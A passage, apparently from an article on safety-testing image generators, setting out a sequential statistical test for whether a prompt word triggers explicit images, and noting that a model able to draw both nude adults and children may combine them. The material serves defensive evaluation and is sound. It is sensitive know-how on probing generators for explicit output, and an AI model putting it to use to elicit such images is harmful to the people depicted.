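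If the test allows a false-alarm risk of at most about 1 in 400 and a 5% risk of missing a real association, four flagged images among the first 37 would confirm that the word is associated with explicit content. If the first 36 images were all clean, the word would be cleared. For a word with a true rate of 9%, the test would typically produce four or five explicit images instead of 18. The calculation assumes that the images are independent, so each should come from a different prompt.

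None of these methods can measure how often a model produces illegal images. A developer without an authorisation can still legally test separately whether a model draws nude adults and whether it draws children in everyday scenes. If it does both, it may be able to combine the two, since generators often combine things that rarely appear together in training data. The developer then has reason to remove one of these abilities, or to keep the model private until an authorised tester has examined it.
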